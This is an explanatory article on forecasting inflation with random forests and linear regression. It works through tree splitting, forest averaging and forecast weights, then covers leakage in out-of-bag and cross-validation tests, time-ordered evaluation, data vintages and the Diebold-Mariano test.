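# Random forests and linear regression for forecasting inflation: accuracy on unseen data and interpretability

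## How do a linear regression and a random forest each forecast inflation?

Inflation is the rate at which the general level of prices rises. Central banks forecast it a year or two ahead because a change in interest rates takes about that long to affect prices. Firms, unions and finance ministries use inflation forecasts in contracts, wage claims and budgets. Most statistical forecasts have come from linear regression, which predicts inflation as a constant plus a fixed multiple of each predictor, such as unemployment, the oil price or past inflation. More recently, economists have tried machine-learning methods. A prominent one is the random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Leo Breiman introduced it in *Random Forests* (2001).

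In a linear regression, the economist specifies the shape of the relationship between inflation and its predictors, then estimates the coefficients from the data. A random forest instead learns the shape by repeatedly splitting the data. Economists disagree about whether this flexibility reduces errors on new data, and about how much it matters that a forest can't be read like an equation.

### The target and the horizon

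Statistical offices track prices with an index, such as the consumer price index (CPI) or its harmonised European version, the HICP. Headline inflation is the growth of the whole index. Core inflation leaves out food and energy, whose prices swing the most. *What does machine learning say about the drivers of inflation?* (Kohlscheen, 2021), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, covers 20 advanced economies from 2000 to mid-2021. In this sample, quarterly headline inflation averaged 1.87% at an annual rate with a standard deviation of 3.20, while core inflation averaged 1.59% with a standard deviation of 1.61.

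Inflation can be calculated over different periods from the same price index. Month-on-month inflation is the percentage change in the index from the previous month, and year-on-year inflation is the percentage change from the same month a year earlier. If the index stood at 120 last March and stands at 123 this March, year-on-year inflation is 2.5%. Quarterly work often uses the change over one quarter, scaled up to an annual rate. Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, compute this rate as 400 times the log of the ratio of this quarter's index to last quarter's.

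The choice of inflation measure affects how difficult the forecast is. Eleven of the twelve monthly changes in this month's year-on-year rate were also in last month's, so the rate moves slowly and almost any method forecasts it well one month ahead. Annualised quarterly inflation is more volatile, so a half-point error is relatively larger for the year-on-year rate. Errors from different papers are comparable only if the papers forecast the same measure.

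The forecast horizon, h, is how far ahead the forecast looks. Most of the studies that compare forests with regressions use a direct forecast, which Berben, Rasiawan and de Winter (2025), in *Forecasting Dutch inflation using machine learning methods*, write as

$$y_{t+h} = G_h(x_t) + \varepsilon_{t+h}$$

Here $x_t$ is the set of predictors known at date t, $y_{t+h}$ is inflation h months later, $\varepsilon_{t+h}$ is the error, and $G_h$ is the rule that turns the predictors into a forecast. The forecaster fits a separate rule for each horizon, pairing each past month's predictors with inflation h months later. She then applies the rule to today's predictors to get a forecast. At a 12-month horizon, the newest pair matches predictors from a year ago with today's inflation, so the rule is always fitted to somewhat old examples.

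An alternative is an iterated forecast, which predicts one step ahead, treats the prediction as data, and repeats until it reaches the same horizon. Berben and colleagues at the Dutch central bank also use a path-average forecast, in which they predict each of the next h monthly changes separately and chain them into a year-on-year rate. All of these approaches work with either a linear regression or a random forest, which differ in the form of $G_h$.

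### The linear family

The simplest linear model is the random walk, which has nothing to estimate and forecasts that inflation will stay at its latest value. Some papers take that value to be inflation over the past year and others over the past month, sometimes with a constant drift added. In the Dutch data, the version with monthly changes and a drift had the lowest error of the simple benchmarks in 23 of 48 combinations of horizon and inflation series, so Berben and colleagues used it as the benchmark for all their other models.

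An AR model regresses inflation on its own past values. With one past value, an AR(1), the forecast is $a + b\,y_t$, where $y_t$ is inflation today. If $a$ is 0.4 and $b$ is 0.8, inflation of 4% today gives a forecast of 3.6%, and inflation of 1% gives 1.2%. Both forecasts are closer than today's inflation to the model's long-run average of 2%. Inflation of 2% gives a forecast of 2%. When $a$ is zero and $b$ is one, the model is the random walk.

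A Phillips curve adds economic slack. The San Francisco Fed's *Can the Phillips Curve Help Forecast Inflation?* explains that inflation tends to rise when unemployment is below its equilibrium rate, known as the NAIRU (non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment), and to fall when unemployment is above it. The forecasting version in Stock and Watson's 2007 paper predicts the future change in inflation from a constant, recent changes in inflation, the unemployment rate (or another measure of activity) and recent changes in that measure. Suppose a simplified version has only a constant of 1.5 and a coefficient of −0.3 on unemployment. It predicts that inflation will fall by 0.6 percentage points at 7% unemployment and hold steady at 5%, since 1.5 − 0.3 × 5 = 0. The NAIRU in this model is therefore 5%, the unemployment rate at which the equation gives zero.

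Ordinary least squares (OLS) chooses the coefficients in these equations that minimise the sum of squared gaps between actual and fitted inflation. When the data cover many countries, the forecaster can fit a pooled regression, which is one equation for all countries and dates. Kohlscheen fits one to 4,941 observations with six predictors: lagged inflation, professional forecasters' expectations for the next 12 months, the output gap (how far GDP is above or below its estimated potential, in per cent), the change in the oil price, the change in the exchange rate, and producer-price inflation in the United States, the euro area and China. The equation explains 39% of the variation in current-quarter inflation. Its coefficient on expectations is 1.99, so one percentage point more of expected inflation goes with about two points more of actual inflation, with the other five predictors held fixed.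 Using a single equation keeps the results short enough for a small table, but it requires the strong assumption that this coefficient is the same for Estonia and Switzerland, in both 2003 and 2020.

OLS runs into trouble when predictors are many. The Dutch dataset has 129 monthly series. With four statistical summaries of them added and four lags of everything, Berben and colleagues have 532 potential predictors, and they fit each model on a window of 216 months. With more coefficients than observations, infinitely many equations fit the past perfectly, and nearly all of them forecast badly. Penalised regression is the usual repair. It minimises

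$$\sum_t (y_{t+h} - \beta x_t)^2 + \lambda J(\beta)$$

where the second term charges for large coefficients and λ sets the price. Ridge regression charges for the sum of squared coefficients. The lasso charges for the sum of their absolute values, and the elastic net mixes the two charges (half and half in the Dutch study).

Ridge and the lasso shrink coefficients differently. Suppose two uncorrelated predictors, each scaled so that its squared values sum to one, have OLS coefficients of 0.8 and 0.1, and λ is 0.5. Ridge divides both coefficients by 1.5, which leaves 0.53 and 0.07. The lasso subtracts 0.25 from each and stops at zero, which leaves 0.55 and 0. The lasso can therefore drop weak predictors, while ridge keeps them with smaller coefficients. Shrinking the coefficients adds some bias in both methods but makes the estimates vary less from one sample to the next. The forecaster chooses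 λ with a statistical criterion or by trying values on held-back parts of the training data.

### Why the simple benchmarks earned respect

Machine-learning forecasts of inflation are compared with a naive forecast, that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year, because more complex linear models have often failed to beat it. *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* (Atkeson and Ohanian, 2001) tested three sets of Phillips-curve forecasts, including those of the Federal Reserve Board. None of the three was more accurate than the naive forecast over the preceding 15 years, and the models predicted the direction of change no better than a coin flip.

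Stock and Watson found that inflation became easier to forecast from 1984, but that it became harder to improve on a simple autoregressive (AR) model. They made a forecast at each past date using only earlier data. At a one-year horizon, the Phillips curve with unemployment had a mean squared error 12% below the AR model's in 1970–1983, but 48% above it in 1984–2004. Every method's errors shrank between the two periods, and the AR model's root mean squared error (RMSE, a typical size of error) fell from 1.89 points to 0.62.

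Their explanation splits inflation into a slow trend and passing noise. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the quarterly shocks to the trend had a standard deviation of nearly 1.5 percentage points; after 1990 it was below 0.2. When the trend hardly moves, averaging the last four quarters removes much of the noise and gives something close to the best available forecast, but when the trend moves a lot, the average is out of date. The naive forecast therefore did well because of the period, and Atkeson and Ohanian's result does not generalize well to other periods. Before 1984, their four-quarter average had nearly twice the mean squared error of the AR model when forecasting the next quarter.

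Stock and Watson, in *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, tested 192 forecasting procedures on five measures of US inflation. Phillips-curve forecasts improved accuracy in some periods, such as the late 1990s, and reduced it in others, such as the middle of that decade. Since about 1985, they have not on average beaten good forecasts based on past inflation alone. Faust and Wright (2013), in *Forecasting Inflation*, compared many methods and found that surveys of human forecasters beat the models, often by a wide margin. A forecast that moved smoothly from the survey's figure for the current quarter to its long-run figure was competitive with the surveys.

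Over 1984–2004, the random walk had a lower mean squared error than the AR model, by 11% when forecasting one year ahead and 16% when forecasting two years ahead. A forest that beats only the AR model over those years and horizons has therefore beaten a weak benchmark.

### Growing one tree

A random forest consists of regression trees. A regression tree sorts past observations into final groups, called leaves, by a sequence of yes-or-no splits on the predictors, such as whether the output gap is below −1.5. For a new observation, the tree follows the splits to a leaf and predicts the average outcome of the past observations there.

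An algorithm chooses the splits. At each step it tries every predictor k and every threshold $t_k$, divides the observations into two sets A and B, and keeps the split that minimises

$$\frac{S_A \cdot MSE(A) + S_B \cdot MSE(B)}{S}$$

In Kohlscheen's formula, S is the number of observations in a set, and MSE is the mean squared distance of the set's outcomes from their average. The numerator is therefore the total squared error after the split. The algorithm then splits A and B in the same way and continues until a stopping rule applies. Kohlscheen's main forest splits a group only if it has at least 10 observations. The search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split at each step without checking whether a worse split now, combined with a later one, would reduce the error more.

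Take an invented economy with six quarters of data.

| Output gap | Inflation | Fitted line | One-split tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| −2 | 1.0 | 1.12 | 0.75 |
| −1 | 1.9 | 1.43 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.74 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.05 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.36 | 2.00 |

Inflation climbs as the economy comes out of a deep slump and then levels off at about 2%. Ordinary least squares (OLS) fits a line with a slope of 0.31 and an intercept of 1.74, and its squared errors add up to 0.53. The line is too high when the slump is deepest, too low in the middle of the range, and too high again when the economy is strongest.

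The tree can cut the data in five places. Cutting between −3 and −2 leaves a total squared error of 0.82, between −2 and −1 leaves 0.145, between −1 and 0 leaves 1.01, between 0 and 1 leaves 1.58, and between 1 and 2 leaves 2.02. The algorithm chooses the cut with the smallest error, between −2 and −1. The left leaf averages 0.75 and the right leaf averages 2.0. The tree's error is just over a quarter of the line's.

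If the economy overheats to a gap of 4, beyond anything in the data, the line predicts about 3.0 because it extends the average slope. The tree puts the new quarter in its right leaf and predicts 2.0, extending the last flat stretch. We can't tell from the six observations which prediction is right.

The comparison slightly favors the tree, which has three fitted numbers (its cut and two averages) to the line's two. With enough further cuts, each leaf would hold one quarter and the tree's error would fall to zero. A linear regression can also include a kink, because "linear" refers to how the coefficients enter the equation. Suppose a forecaster suspects that slack matters only below −1 and replaces the gap with −1 wherever it is higher. Least squares then gives a total squared error of 0.07, half the tree's, and predicts 1.98 at a gap of 4. However, the forecaster has to think of the kink,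 whereas the tree's fitting procedure finds the cut from the data.

Kohlscheen reports a similar pattern for the 20 economies. When he varies the output gap in his forest and holds the other predictors at their means, most of the link with inflation appears at gaps below −1, and an overheating economy adds little to inflation. The pooled equation on the same data applies the same coefficient in slumps and booms, 0.032 points of inflation per point of output gap.

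Trees also capture interactions, where the effect of one predictor depends on another. For example, a rise in the oil price might feed into consumer prices when the economy is running near capacity, but not in a deep slump, when firms absorb it because they cannot pass it on. A tree can split on the output gap first and then on the oil price only in the branch where the gap is high. A linear regression without interaction terms has a single oil coefficient, which would overstate the effect of oil prices in a slump and understate it near capacity.

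The economist can account for this too in a regression, by adding the product of the two predictors so that the effect of oil varies with the gap. Six predictors give 15 such products, few enough to try them all, but the 532 in the Dutch dataset give 141,246. A forest's advantage here depends heavily on how many predictors there are and how much the economist already knows about which ones work together.

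### From one tree to a forest

A single deep tree is a poor forecaster. Move a few observations and the first cut may land somewhere else, after which every later cut changes too. Breiman turned that instability to use by growing many trees on purpose-made variations of the data and averaging them. The recipe for a forest of B trees is short:

1. Draw a random resample of the training observations, as many as there were originally, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. Statisticians call this a bootstrap.
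2. Grow a tree on the resample. At every split, let the algorithm choose only among a fresh random subset of the predictors.
3. Repeat until there are B trees.
4. To forecast, run the new observation down every tree and average the B predictions.

Each resample leaves out a bit over a third of the observations, which are used to calculate the out-of-bag error, a built-in check on the forest's accuracy. *Simplifying Random Forests' Probabilistic Forecasts* (Koster and Krüger, 2024) gives two common choices for the number of predictors to consider at each split, either the square root of the total or a third of it. With 532 predictors, these rules give 23 and 177, while with Kohlscheen's six predictors, both give two.

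The number of trees and the way data are sampled vary between studies. Kohlscheen grows 1,000 trees, each on a random two-thirds of the sample, while the Dutch study grows 500. Drawing months one at a time breaks up their order, which is a problem because neighbouring months resemble each other. *Forecasting inflation using disaggregates and machine learning*, a 2023 paper on forecasting a price index through its components, therefore draws whole blocks of consecutive dates.

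In the six-quarter economy, suppose one resample contains each quarter once. Its tree cuts halfway between −2 and −1, at −1.5. Another resample draws the −2 quarter twice and leaves out the −1 quarter, so its tree cuts halfway between −2 and 0, at −1. For a new quarter with a gap of −1.4, the first tree predicts 2.0 and the second predicts 0.83, for an average of 1.42. Each tree's forecast jumps once, at its cut. The average of the two makes two smaller jumps, and the average of several hundred trees comes close to a smooth curve that bends where the data bend.

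### Why averaging helps, and where it stops

*Hedging Forecast Combinations With an Application to the Random Forest* (Beck, Kozbur and Wolf, 2023) splits a forecast's expected squared error into squared bias and variance. Bias is a method's average error. Deep trees have little bias because they can follow almost any shape, but they have high variance, which averaging their forecasts reduces.

How far it does so depends on how alike the trees are. Let the prediction of each tree have variance $s^2$ across possible resamples and random subsets, and let any two trees have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by $B^2$. There are B variances, each $s^2$, and B(B − 1) covariances, each $\rho s^2$. Collecting terms gives

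$$\rho s^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)s^2}{B}$$

Adding trees shrinks the right-hand term towards zero but doesn't change the left-hand term. With $s^2$ equal to 1 and a correlation of 0.6, the variance is 0.64 with ten trees, 0.604 with a hundred, and about 0.6 with a million. With a correlation of 0.2, it is 0.208 with a hundred trees. Once a forest is large, reducing the variance much further therefore requires making the trees less correlated.

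A random forest considers only a random subset of the predictors at each split, which makes the trees' mistakes less alike. If expected inflation is the strongest predictor, nearly every tree grown on all the predictors will split on it first, and the trees will make much the same mistakes. When expected inflation is left out of many of the splits, some trees must start from oil prices or producer prices. Each of those trees is a bit less accurate alone. Breiman described this trade-off for classification trees, and the same ideas apply to regression. The forest's error depends on the strength of the individual trees and the correlation between them. Smaller subsets lower both strength and correlation, and no formula gives the best size in advance.

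Kohlscheen's results for inflation roughly match the formula. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the first ten or so trees, and going from 100 trees to 1,000 lowered the RMSE on held-out data only from 0.572 to 0.567. The main drawback of adding trees is longer computing time. Breiman proved that a forest's error converges to a limit as the number of trees grows, so adding trees does not in itself make the forest fit noise.

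Forecasters were averaging forecasts long before random forests existed. Beck and colleagues point out that a random forest is an equal-weighted combination of forecasts, and that equal weights have been hard to beat with more elaborate methods. They found an improvement on 14 benchmark datasets by letting some trees have negative weights, but none of those datasets were time series. They warn that macroeconomic series are short and prone to breaks, which makes better weights harder to estimate.

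### A forest's forecast as an average of past inflation

The averaging has a consequence that is easy to miss among several hundred trees. A tree predicts the mean outcome in one leaf. It therefore gives each past observation in that leaf a weight of one over the leaf's size, and every other observation a weight of zero. Average over the trees and the forest's forecast becomes

$$\hat{y}(x_0) = \sum_i w_i(x_0)\, y_i$$

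where $w_i(x_0)$ is the average weight that past observation i receives when the predictors take the values $x_0$. The weights are never negative and they sum to one. A period gets a large weight if it often lands in the same leaf as the present, so the weight measures how similar the two are, judged on the predictors that the trees found useful.

In the two-tree forest, when the gap is −1.4, the tree with the cut at −1.5 gives a weight of 1/4 to each of the four quarters with gaps from −1 to 2. The other tree gives 1/3 to the quarter with a gap of −3 and 2/3 to the quarter with a gap of −2, which appeared twice in its resample. Averaging the two trees' weights gives 1/6, 1/3, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/8 for the six quarters, ordered from the lowest gap to the highest. Multiplying each quarter's inflation rate by its weight and adding the results gives 1.42 again.

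In practice, a forest's weights can be quite concentrated. Koster and Krüger trained a forest on German survey data to predict salaries. For a 47-year-old man in financial services, it predicted 84,705 euros, against an actual 83,279. Only 171 of the many thousands of training observations had any weight, and the top five held 47% of it. Three of those five were observations of the same man in earlier years. In an inflation forecast, the weights fall on past dates, and economists know something about the conditions at those times. In *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts*, Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2024) calculated such weights for a range of models, including forests, and found that all of them gave weight to the 1970s when forecasting the US inflation peak of the second quarter of 2022.

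Linear regressions have the same form, which surprises people more. An OLS forecast is also a weighted sum of past outcomes. With one predictor and n observations, the weight on observation i is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_0 - \bar{x})(x_i - \bar{x})}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the predictor. These weights sum to one as well, but they can be negative. At a gap of 4 in the invented economy, the line puts 0.81 on the quarter with a gap of 2, 0.55 on the quarter with a gap of 1, and −0.48 on the deepest slump. Low inflation in the slump pushes the forecast for the boom up, because a straight line treats a boom as a slump with the sign reversed. The one-split tree gives the slump no weight at all.

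Negative weights can be large. In slides from March 2026, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues report them for a factor-augmented autoregression, a linear model that condenses many series into a few, used to forecast US GDP growth in the Great Recession. For the fourth quarter of 2008, its negative weights totaled −1.68 and its positive weights 2.68, since the weights sum to 1. The forecast therefore relied heavily on the assumption that opposite conditions bring opposite outcomes.

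A random forest's forecast is a weighted average of the inflation rates in its training data. The weights are never negative and sum to one, so the forecast always lies between the lowest and highest of those rates. This limit matters when inflation leaves its past range, as Dutch headline inflation did on its way to 17.1% in September 2022. A linear regression can forecast inflation outside that range, but the accuracy of those forecasts depends on whether the slope estimated from past data still holds.

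## How can a forecast be tested on data the model has not seen?

A model's errors on its own training data are a poor guide to how accurately it will forecast, especially when the model is flexible. In Kohlscheen's forest, letting the trees split groups as small as 4 observations, instead of stopping at 120, reduces the RMSE on the training data from 0.547 to 0.276. On observations kept out of the fitting, the RMSE falls only from 0.601 to 0.565.

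Economists compare forests and regressions on data they did not use to fit the models. Leaving out random months tests how well a model fills gaps in an otherwise complete history, but a central bank needs to know how well the model would have forecast months that came after all the data used to fit it.

### The out-of-bag error

The out-of-bag error tests a forest on the observations that its trees' resamples missed. Breiman's procedure has three steps:

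1. For each tree, record which observations its resample missed.
2. For each observation, average the predictions of only those trees whose resample missed it.
3. Compare these averages with the actual outcomes. The mean squared difference is the out-of-bag error, and its square root is the out-of-bag RMSE.

A resample takes n draws from n observations, with replacement. One draw misses a particular observation with probability 1 − 1/n, so all n draws miss it with probability

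$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^n$$

The probability that a bootstrap sample omits a given observation is 0.335 for six observations and 0.367 for the 216 months of the Dutch study. As the number of observations grows, it approaches 1/e, or about 0.368. In a forest of 500 trees, about 184 trees therefore contribute to each out-of-bag prediction.

Breiman cites his earlier experiments, in which the out-of-bag error was as accurate as a test set of the same size as the training set. He concluded that using the out-of-bag error removes the need for a separate test set. He also noted that this error is slightly too high in a small forest, because each prediction averages only about a third of the trees. Janitza and Hornung (2018), in *On the overestimation of random forest's out-of-bag error*, found that the out-of-bag error can also overstate the true error in classification problems, particularly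 with few observations and many predictors. Both biases make a forest look less accurate than it is. Inflation data create a larger problem because the observations are not independent, which makes a forest look more accurate than it is.

### How neighbouring months leak into the test

Leakage means that information about the test outcomes reaches the model during fitting. One cause is overlap between outcomes. Kohlscheen predicts quarterly inflation but calculates it every month, by comparing the price index with its level three months earlier. Neighbouring outcomes therefore share two of their three monthly price changes. For example, the outcomes for March and April both include the changes in February and March.

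Suppose a tree's resample leaves out March. The chance that it also leaves out February is about 0.368, and the same is true of April. The chance that it leaves out both is 0.368², or about 0.135, so at least one adjacent month is in the tree's training data about 86% of the time. In a 500-tree forest, about 184 trees predict March, and about 159 of those were trained on an outcome that includes most of March's outcome.

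A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose monthly price changes are pure noise around a constant, each with variance $\sigma^2$, so that nobody can forecast them. The three-month change then has a variance of $3\sigma^2$, and the best real forecast is its long-run average, with an expected squared error of $3\sigma^2$. If the average of February's and April's three-month changes is used to predict March's, the error is half of January's and March's monthly changes minus half of December's and April's, which has a variance of 4 × ¼ × $\sigma^2$, or $\sigma^2$. The RMSE is therefore 42% lower than the best real forecast's. For year-on-year inflation, the same calculation gives an RMSE that is 71% lower.

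A forest can come close to this without the date as a predictor. Expected inflation, the output gap and the change in the oil price over a year all move slowly, so February, March and April have similar values and often land in the same leaf. The tree then predicts March partly from its neighbours' outcomes. The gain is smaller than in the example because the leaves also contain other months and some trees are trained without one or both neighbours.

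Linear regression benefits much less from random omission. In a pooled regression with seven coefficients and 4,941 observations, the average weight of an observation in its own fitted value is 7/4,941, or 0.14%, and a neighbour with nearly identical predictors gets about the same weight. In a tree that splits every group of 10 or more, a leaf holds at most nine observations, so each has a weight of at least 11%. Random omission can therefore favour a forest over a linear regression even if the two would forecast equally well. The bias comes from flexibility, so a regression with hundreds of predictors and a light penalty would benefit too.

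Using data from several countries can also cause leakage. A jump in the oil price raises inflation in France and Germany in the same month. If the test set includes France in March and the training data include Germany in March, the model is fitted to an outcome partly caused by the same shock.

Karpievitch, Hill and colleagues (2009), in *An Introspective Comparison of Random Forest-Based Classifiers*, studied a similar problem in medicine, where laboratories often measure each patient's blood sample several times. When an ordinary forest sampled measurements individually, its out-of-bag error was far too low, because other measurements of the same patient were in the training data. But on separate test data, the forest was about as accurate as one that sampled all of a patient's measurements together. If the same holds for inflation, leakage would make the reported accuracy too high without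 making the forest much worse.

### When cross-validation works

In K-fold cross-validation, the forecaster shuffles the observations and splits them into K groups, often ten. She fits the model on all but one group, tests it on the remaining group, and repeats this until every group has been the test group. A random hold-out test does this only once, with a single test group. Shuffling, like random resampling, puts months adjacent to the test months in the training data. With ten groups, a test month has at least one adjacent month in the training data about 99% of the time.

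However, ordinary K-fold cross-validation can be used for purely autoregressive models whose errors are uncorrelated, as Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed in *A note on the validity of cross-validation*. If the model includes enough past values, its error in predicting inflation one month is unrelated to its error the next, so having the next month in the training data should not help.

Most comparisons of forests and regressions don't meet these conditions. The models usually include predictors other than past inflation. Direct forecasts more than one month ahead also have correlated errors, even when the model is correct. For example, if oil prices jump unexpectedly in June, the 12-month forecasts made in January and February of that year will both miss it. Measuring quarterly inflation every month causes the same kind of correlation.

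Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that even the exception is too generous. Write inflation in month i as a predictable part $\mu_i$ plus a shock $\varepsilon_i$, and let $\tilde\mu_i$ be the prediction of a model fitted without that month. The squared test error is

$$(\mu_i+\varepsilon_i-\tilde\mu_i)^2=\varepsilon_i^2+2(\mu_i-\tilde\mu_i)\varepsilon_i+(\mu_i-\tilde\mu_i)^2$$

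The squared shock is the same for every model, and the last term measures how far the model is from the truth. Cross-validation ranks models correctly on average if the middle term averages to zero, which requires the prediction to be unrelated to the shock. In an AR(1), the two are generally related. A shock in March raises March's inflation, which is the predictor for April, and April is in the training data. The estimated coefficient therefore depends partly on the March shock, which the test was supposed to keep out. The last month in the sample is the only exception, because no month follows it.

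The bias disappears as the sample grows, but Lusompa does not estimate its size in samples of realistic length. Because the bias can differ between models, it could change which one appears more accurate.

Experiments suggest that the best way to estimate a model's error depends on whether the series is stable. In *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) used eleven methods to estimate a model's error from the first 70% of each of 62 real series, then compared the estimates with its actual error on the remaining 30%. Cross-validation tended to underestimate the error, while tests that kept the time order tended to overestimate it. In the 31 series with a stable mean, variance and autocorrelation, ordinary shuffled cross-validation had the best average rank. In the 31 unstable series, it was among the worst, and tests on later data did best. The main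 results are for a rule-based model, but a random forest and the lasso led to similar conclusions.

Inflation is closer to the unstable group, because its trend moved much more in the 1970s than after 1990. However, the 62 series are half-hourly, hourly or daily, and most are far longer than any inflation series, so the size of the bias may be different for inflation.

### Blocks, gaps and whole periods

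To reduce leakage, the forecaster can leave out runs of consecutive months. In block resampling, the forecaster draws blocks of consecutive months, such as 12 at a time, and joins them until the resample is full. For a sample of 216 months, the table gives the chance that a month left out for testing has at least one adjacent month in the training data.

| Test design | Adjacent month in the training data |
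|---|---|
| Out-of-bag, months drawn one at a time | 86% |
| Random hold-out of one third | 89% |
| Ten-fold cross-validation, shuffled | 99% |
| Out-of-bag, 12-month blocks that can start anywhere | 16% |
| Ten-fold cross-validation, unbroken blocks | 8% |

Blocks still leave some overlap between training and test data, because year-on-year rates share monthly changes even when they are 11 months apart. The forecaster can remove this overlap by also dropping the 11 training months on either side of the test block. For a 12-month block, that leaves out 34 of the 216 months, including the block itself. Keeping only the out-of-bag trees that happen to have missed the 22 surrounding months wouldn't work, because when months are drawn one at a time, fewer than one in a billion of those trees would have missed them all.

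Leaving out a whole period, such as a decade, also deals with slow changes in the trend. For a panel of countries, the forecaster should leave out that period in every country. This is a demanding test of whether a relationship holds outside the training data, but those data still include years after the test period. It can also remove the only examples of high inflation, and a forest can't predict inflation above the highest rate in its training data.

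Block resampling may also improve the forest itself. Goehry, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested it on the hourly electricity use of a university building in *Random Forests for Time Series*. They fitted the forests on January to October, chose the block length on November, and tested on December. Block resampling lowered the RMSE by up to 11%, and the best blocks were about 24 hours long. The gain disappeared when they shuffled the training data first. The results were weaker on series from two forecasting competitions, where block resampling beat the ordinary forest in 57% to 59% of series from one and 49% to 52% from the other.

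Longer blocks make the trees more alike, so averaging them reduces the error less. Goehry and colleagues suggest a block length of one to three times the shortest seasonal cycle. For monthly inflation that would be 12 to 36 months, so each resample of a 216-month window would contain only 6 to 18 blocks.

Researchers disagree on whether to resample the data in blocks. *Machine Learning Advances for Time Series Forecasting* (2020), a survey, uses blocks routinely. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), which estimates Singapore's current GDP growth, keeps the ordinary resample because it is simpler and the forecasts are only one step ahead. *A Simple and Effective Random Forest Modelling for Nonlinear Time Series Data* (2025) argues that blocks can also break up long-lasting dependence, and instead gives the observations in the original series different random weights for each tree.

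The argument that random sampling breaks the time order is weaker when the predictors include past values. Each row of the Dutch data contains four lags of every series, and these stay in place when rows are drawn at random. Goehry and colleagues point out that the order of the rows does not change the tree. For inflation, the stronger reason to sample in blocks is that the out-of-bag error becomes a more realistic estimate of the error on unseen data.

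Theory gives some support for using random forests on time series. Early proofs showed that a forest's predictions approach the best possible ones as the sample grows, but they assumed independent observations. *Random forests for time-dependent processes* (Goehry, 2020) extended them to stationary series, whose statistical behaviour does not change over time, provided the dependence between distant periods fades. The proofs therefore don't cover periods when the inflation trend shifts.

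### Forecasting in time order

In a time-ordered test, an economist forecasts past outcomes as if they had not yet happened, which is why it is also called a pseudo-out-of-sample test. She picks a past date, fits the model using only earlier data, makes a forecast, and compares it with the outcome to find the error. She then moves forward a month and repeats.

The training data can come from an expanding window, which keeps all earlier observations, or a rolling window, which drops the oldest month each time it adds a new one. Berben and colleagues, who make their first forecast in January 2010, use a rolling window partly to protect against structural breaks, which are lasting changes in how inflation behaves. The drawback of a rolling window is that it loses older episodes. For example, an 18-year window ending in 2021 has no data from the high inflation of the 1970s.

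A simpler version is a hold-out test by date. The economist fits the model once on the early years and tests it on the later ones. This preserves the time order, but the result depends heavily on the split date she chooses, and the data used to fit the model become more out of date as the test goes on. Refitting at many dates is slower but more reliable.

Overlapping outcomes are acceptable here as long as each number the model uses was available on the forecast date. In a one-month-ahead forecast of quarterly inflation, for example, two of the three monthly changes have already happened, and a real forecaster would know them.

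For an h-month forecast, this rule applies to the outcome in each training pair as well as to the predictors. Suppose that in December 2019 the economist forecasts inflation for December 2020. The newest pair she may use matches predictors from December 2018 with inflation in December 2019. If she keeps every pair whose predictors date from before December 2019, her training data will include inflation up to November 2020. November's year-on-year rate shares 11 of its 12 monthly changes with the rate she is forecasting. The mistake is easy to make because a spreadsheet sorted by the date of the predictors appears to be in the right order.

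Preparing the data can cause leakage too. Berben and colleagues recalculate their seasonal adjustment in every window, because seasonal factors estimated on the full sample would carry information about later prices into earlier forecasts. Kohlscheen estimates the output gap with a filter that uses no later quarters, unlike the two-sided version. Choosing predictors, penalties or tree settings after looking at the test errors has a similar effect. Cross-validation is a safer way to make these choices if the economist runs it only within each training window. It may still pick a poor setting, but the forecast error will include any resulting loss of accuracy.

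### Publication delays and data vintages

Statistical agencies publish figures late and then revise many of them. At the start of March, a forecaster knows February's exchange rates but may not have industrial production for January. A test that fills in every series up to the end of February gives the model data that nobody had at the time. To avoid this, the economist shifts each series back by its usual publication delay. December's inflation rate comes out in January, so the newest usable training pair is also a month older than in the example above.

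Revisions are harder to deal with. Suppose an agency first reports that industrial production rose by 0.2% and a year later changes this to a fall of 0.5%. A model tested on the latest figures would have the fall as a predictor when forecasters at the time believed production was rising. A data vintage is the set of figures as published on a given date, and a fully real-time test uses the vintage available at each forecast date, both to fit the model and to make the forecast.

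Berben and colleagues account for publication delays but not for revisions to the predictors, because no large archive of data vintages exists for the Netherlands. They acknowledge that this may make the machine-learning models look too accurate, but think it very unlikely to change the ranking of those models meaningfully. They also note that the Dutch inflation figures themselves are not revised after publication.

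Testing on revised data is reasonable for comparing a forest with a ridge regression, since both use the same revised predictors. It is less convincing for comparing either model with a random walk, which uses only past inflation and so gains nothing from the revisions.

### Testing whether the difference is more than luck

Most studies report an RMSE ratio, which is a model's RMSE divided by a benchmark's. A ratio of 0.9 means that the model's typical error was 10% smaller. This could be luck, so many studies add the test that Diebold and Mariano proposed in 1995. For each forecast, calculate the difference between the squared errors of models A and B:

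$$d_t=e_{A,t}^2-e_{B,t}^2$$

With P forecasts at horizon h, the test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V/P}},\qquad \hat V=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k$$

Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, and $\hat\gamma_k$ is their covariance with the differences k months earlier. If the two models are equally accurate on average, the statistic roughly follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

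$\hat V$ includes the covariances because the errors of forecasts made less than h months apart partly reflect the same news. Suppose 120 monthly forecasts at a 12-month horizon give differences that average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1. If the differences were independent, the statistic would be 2.19, which is significant. If their correlation instead falls in equal steps, from 11/12 for neighbouring months to zero at 12 months, $\hat V$ rises from 1 to 12 and the statistic drops to 0.63. The 120 forecasts then contain about as much information as ten independent ones, which is a small number for a test that relies on large samples.

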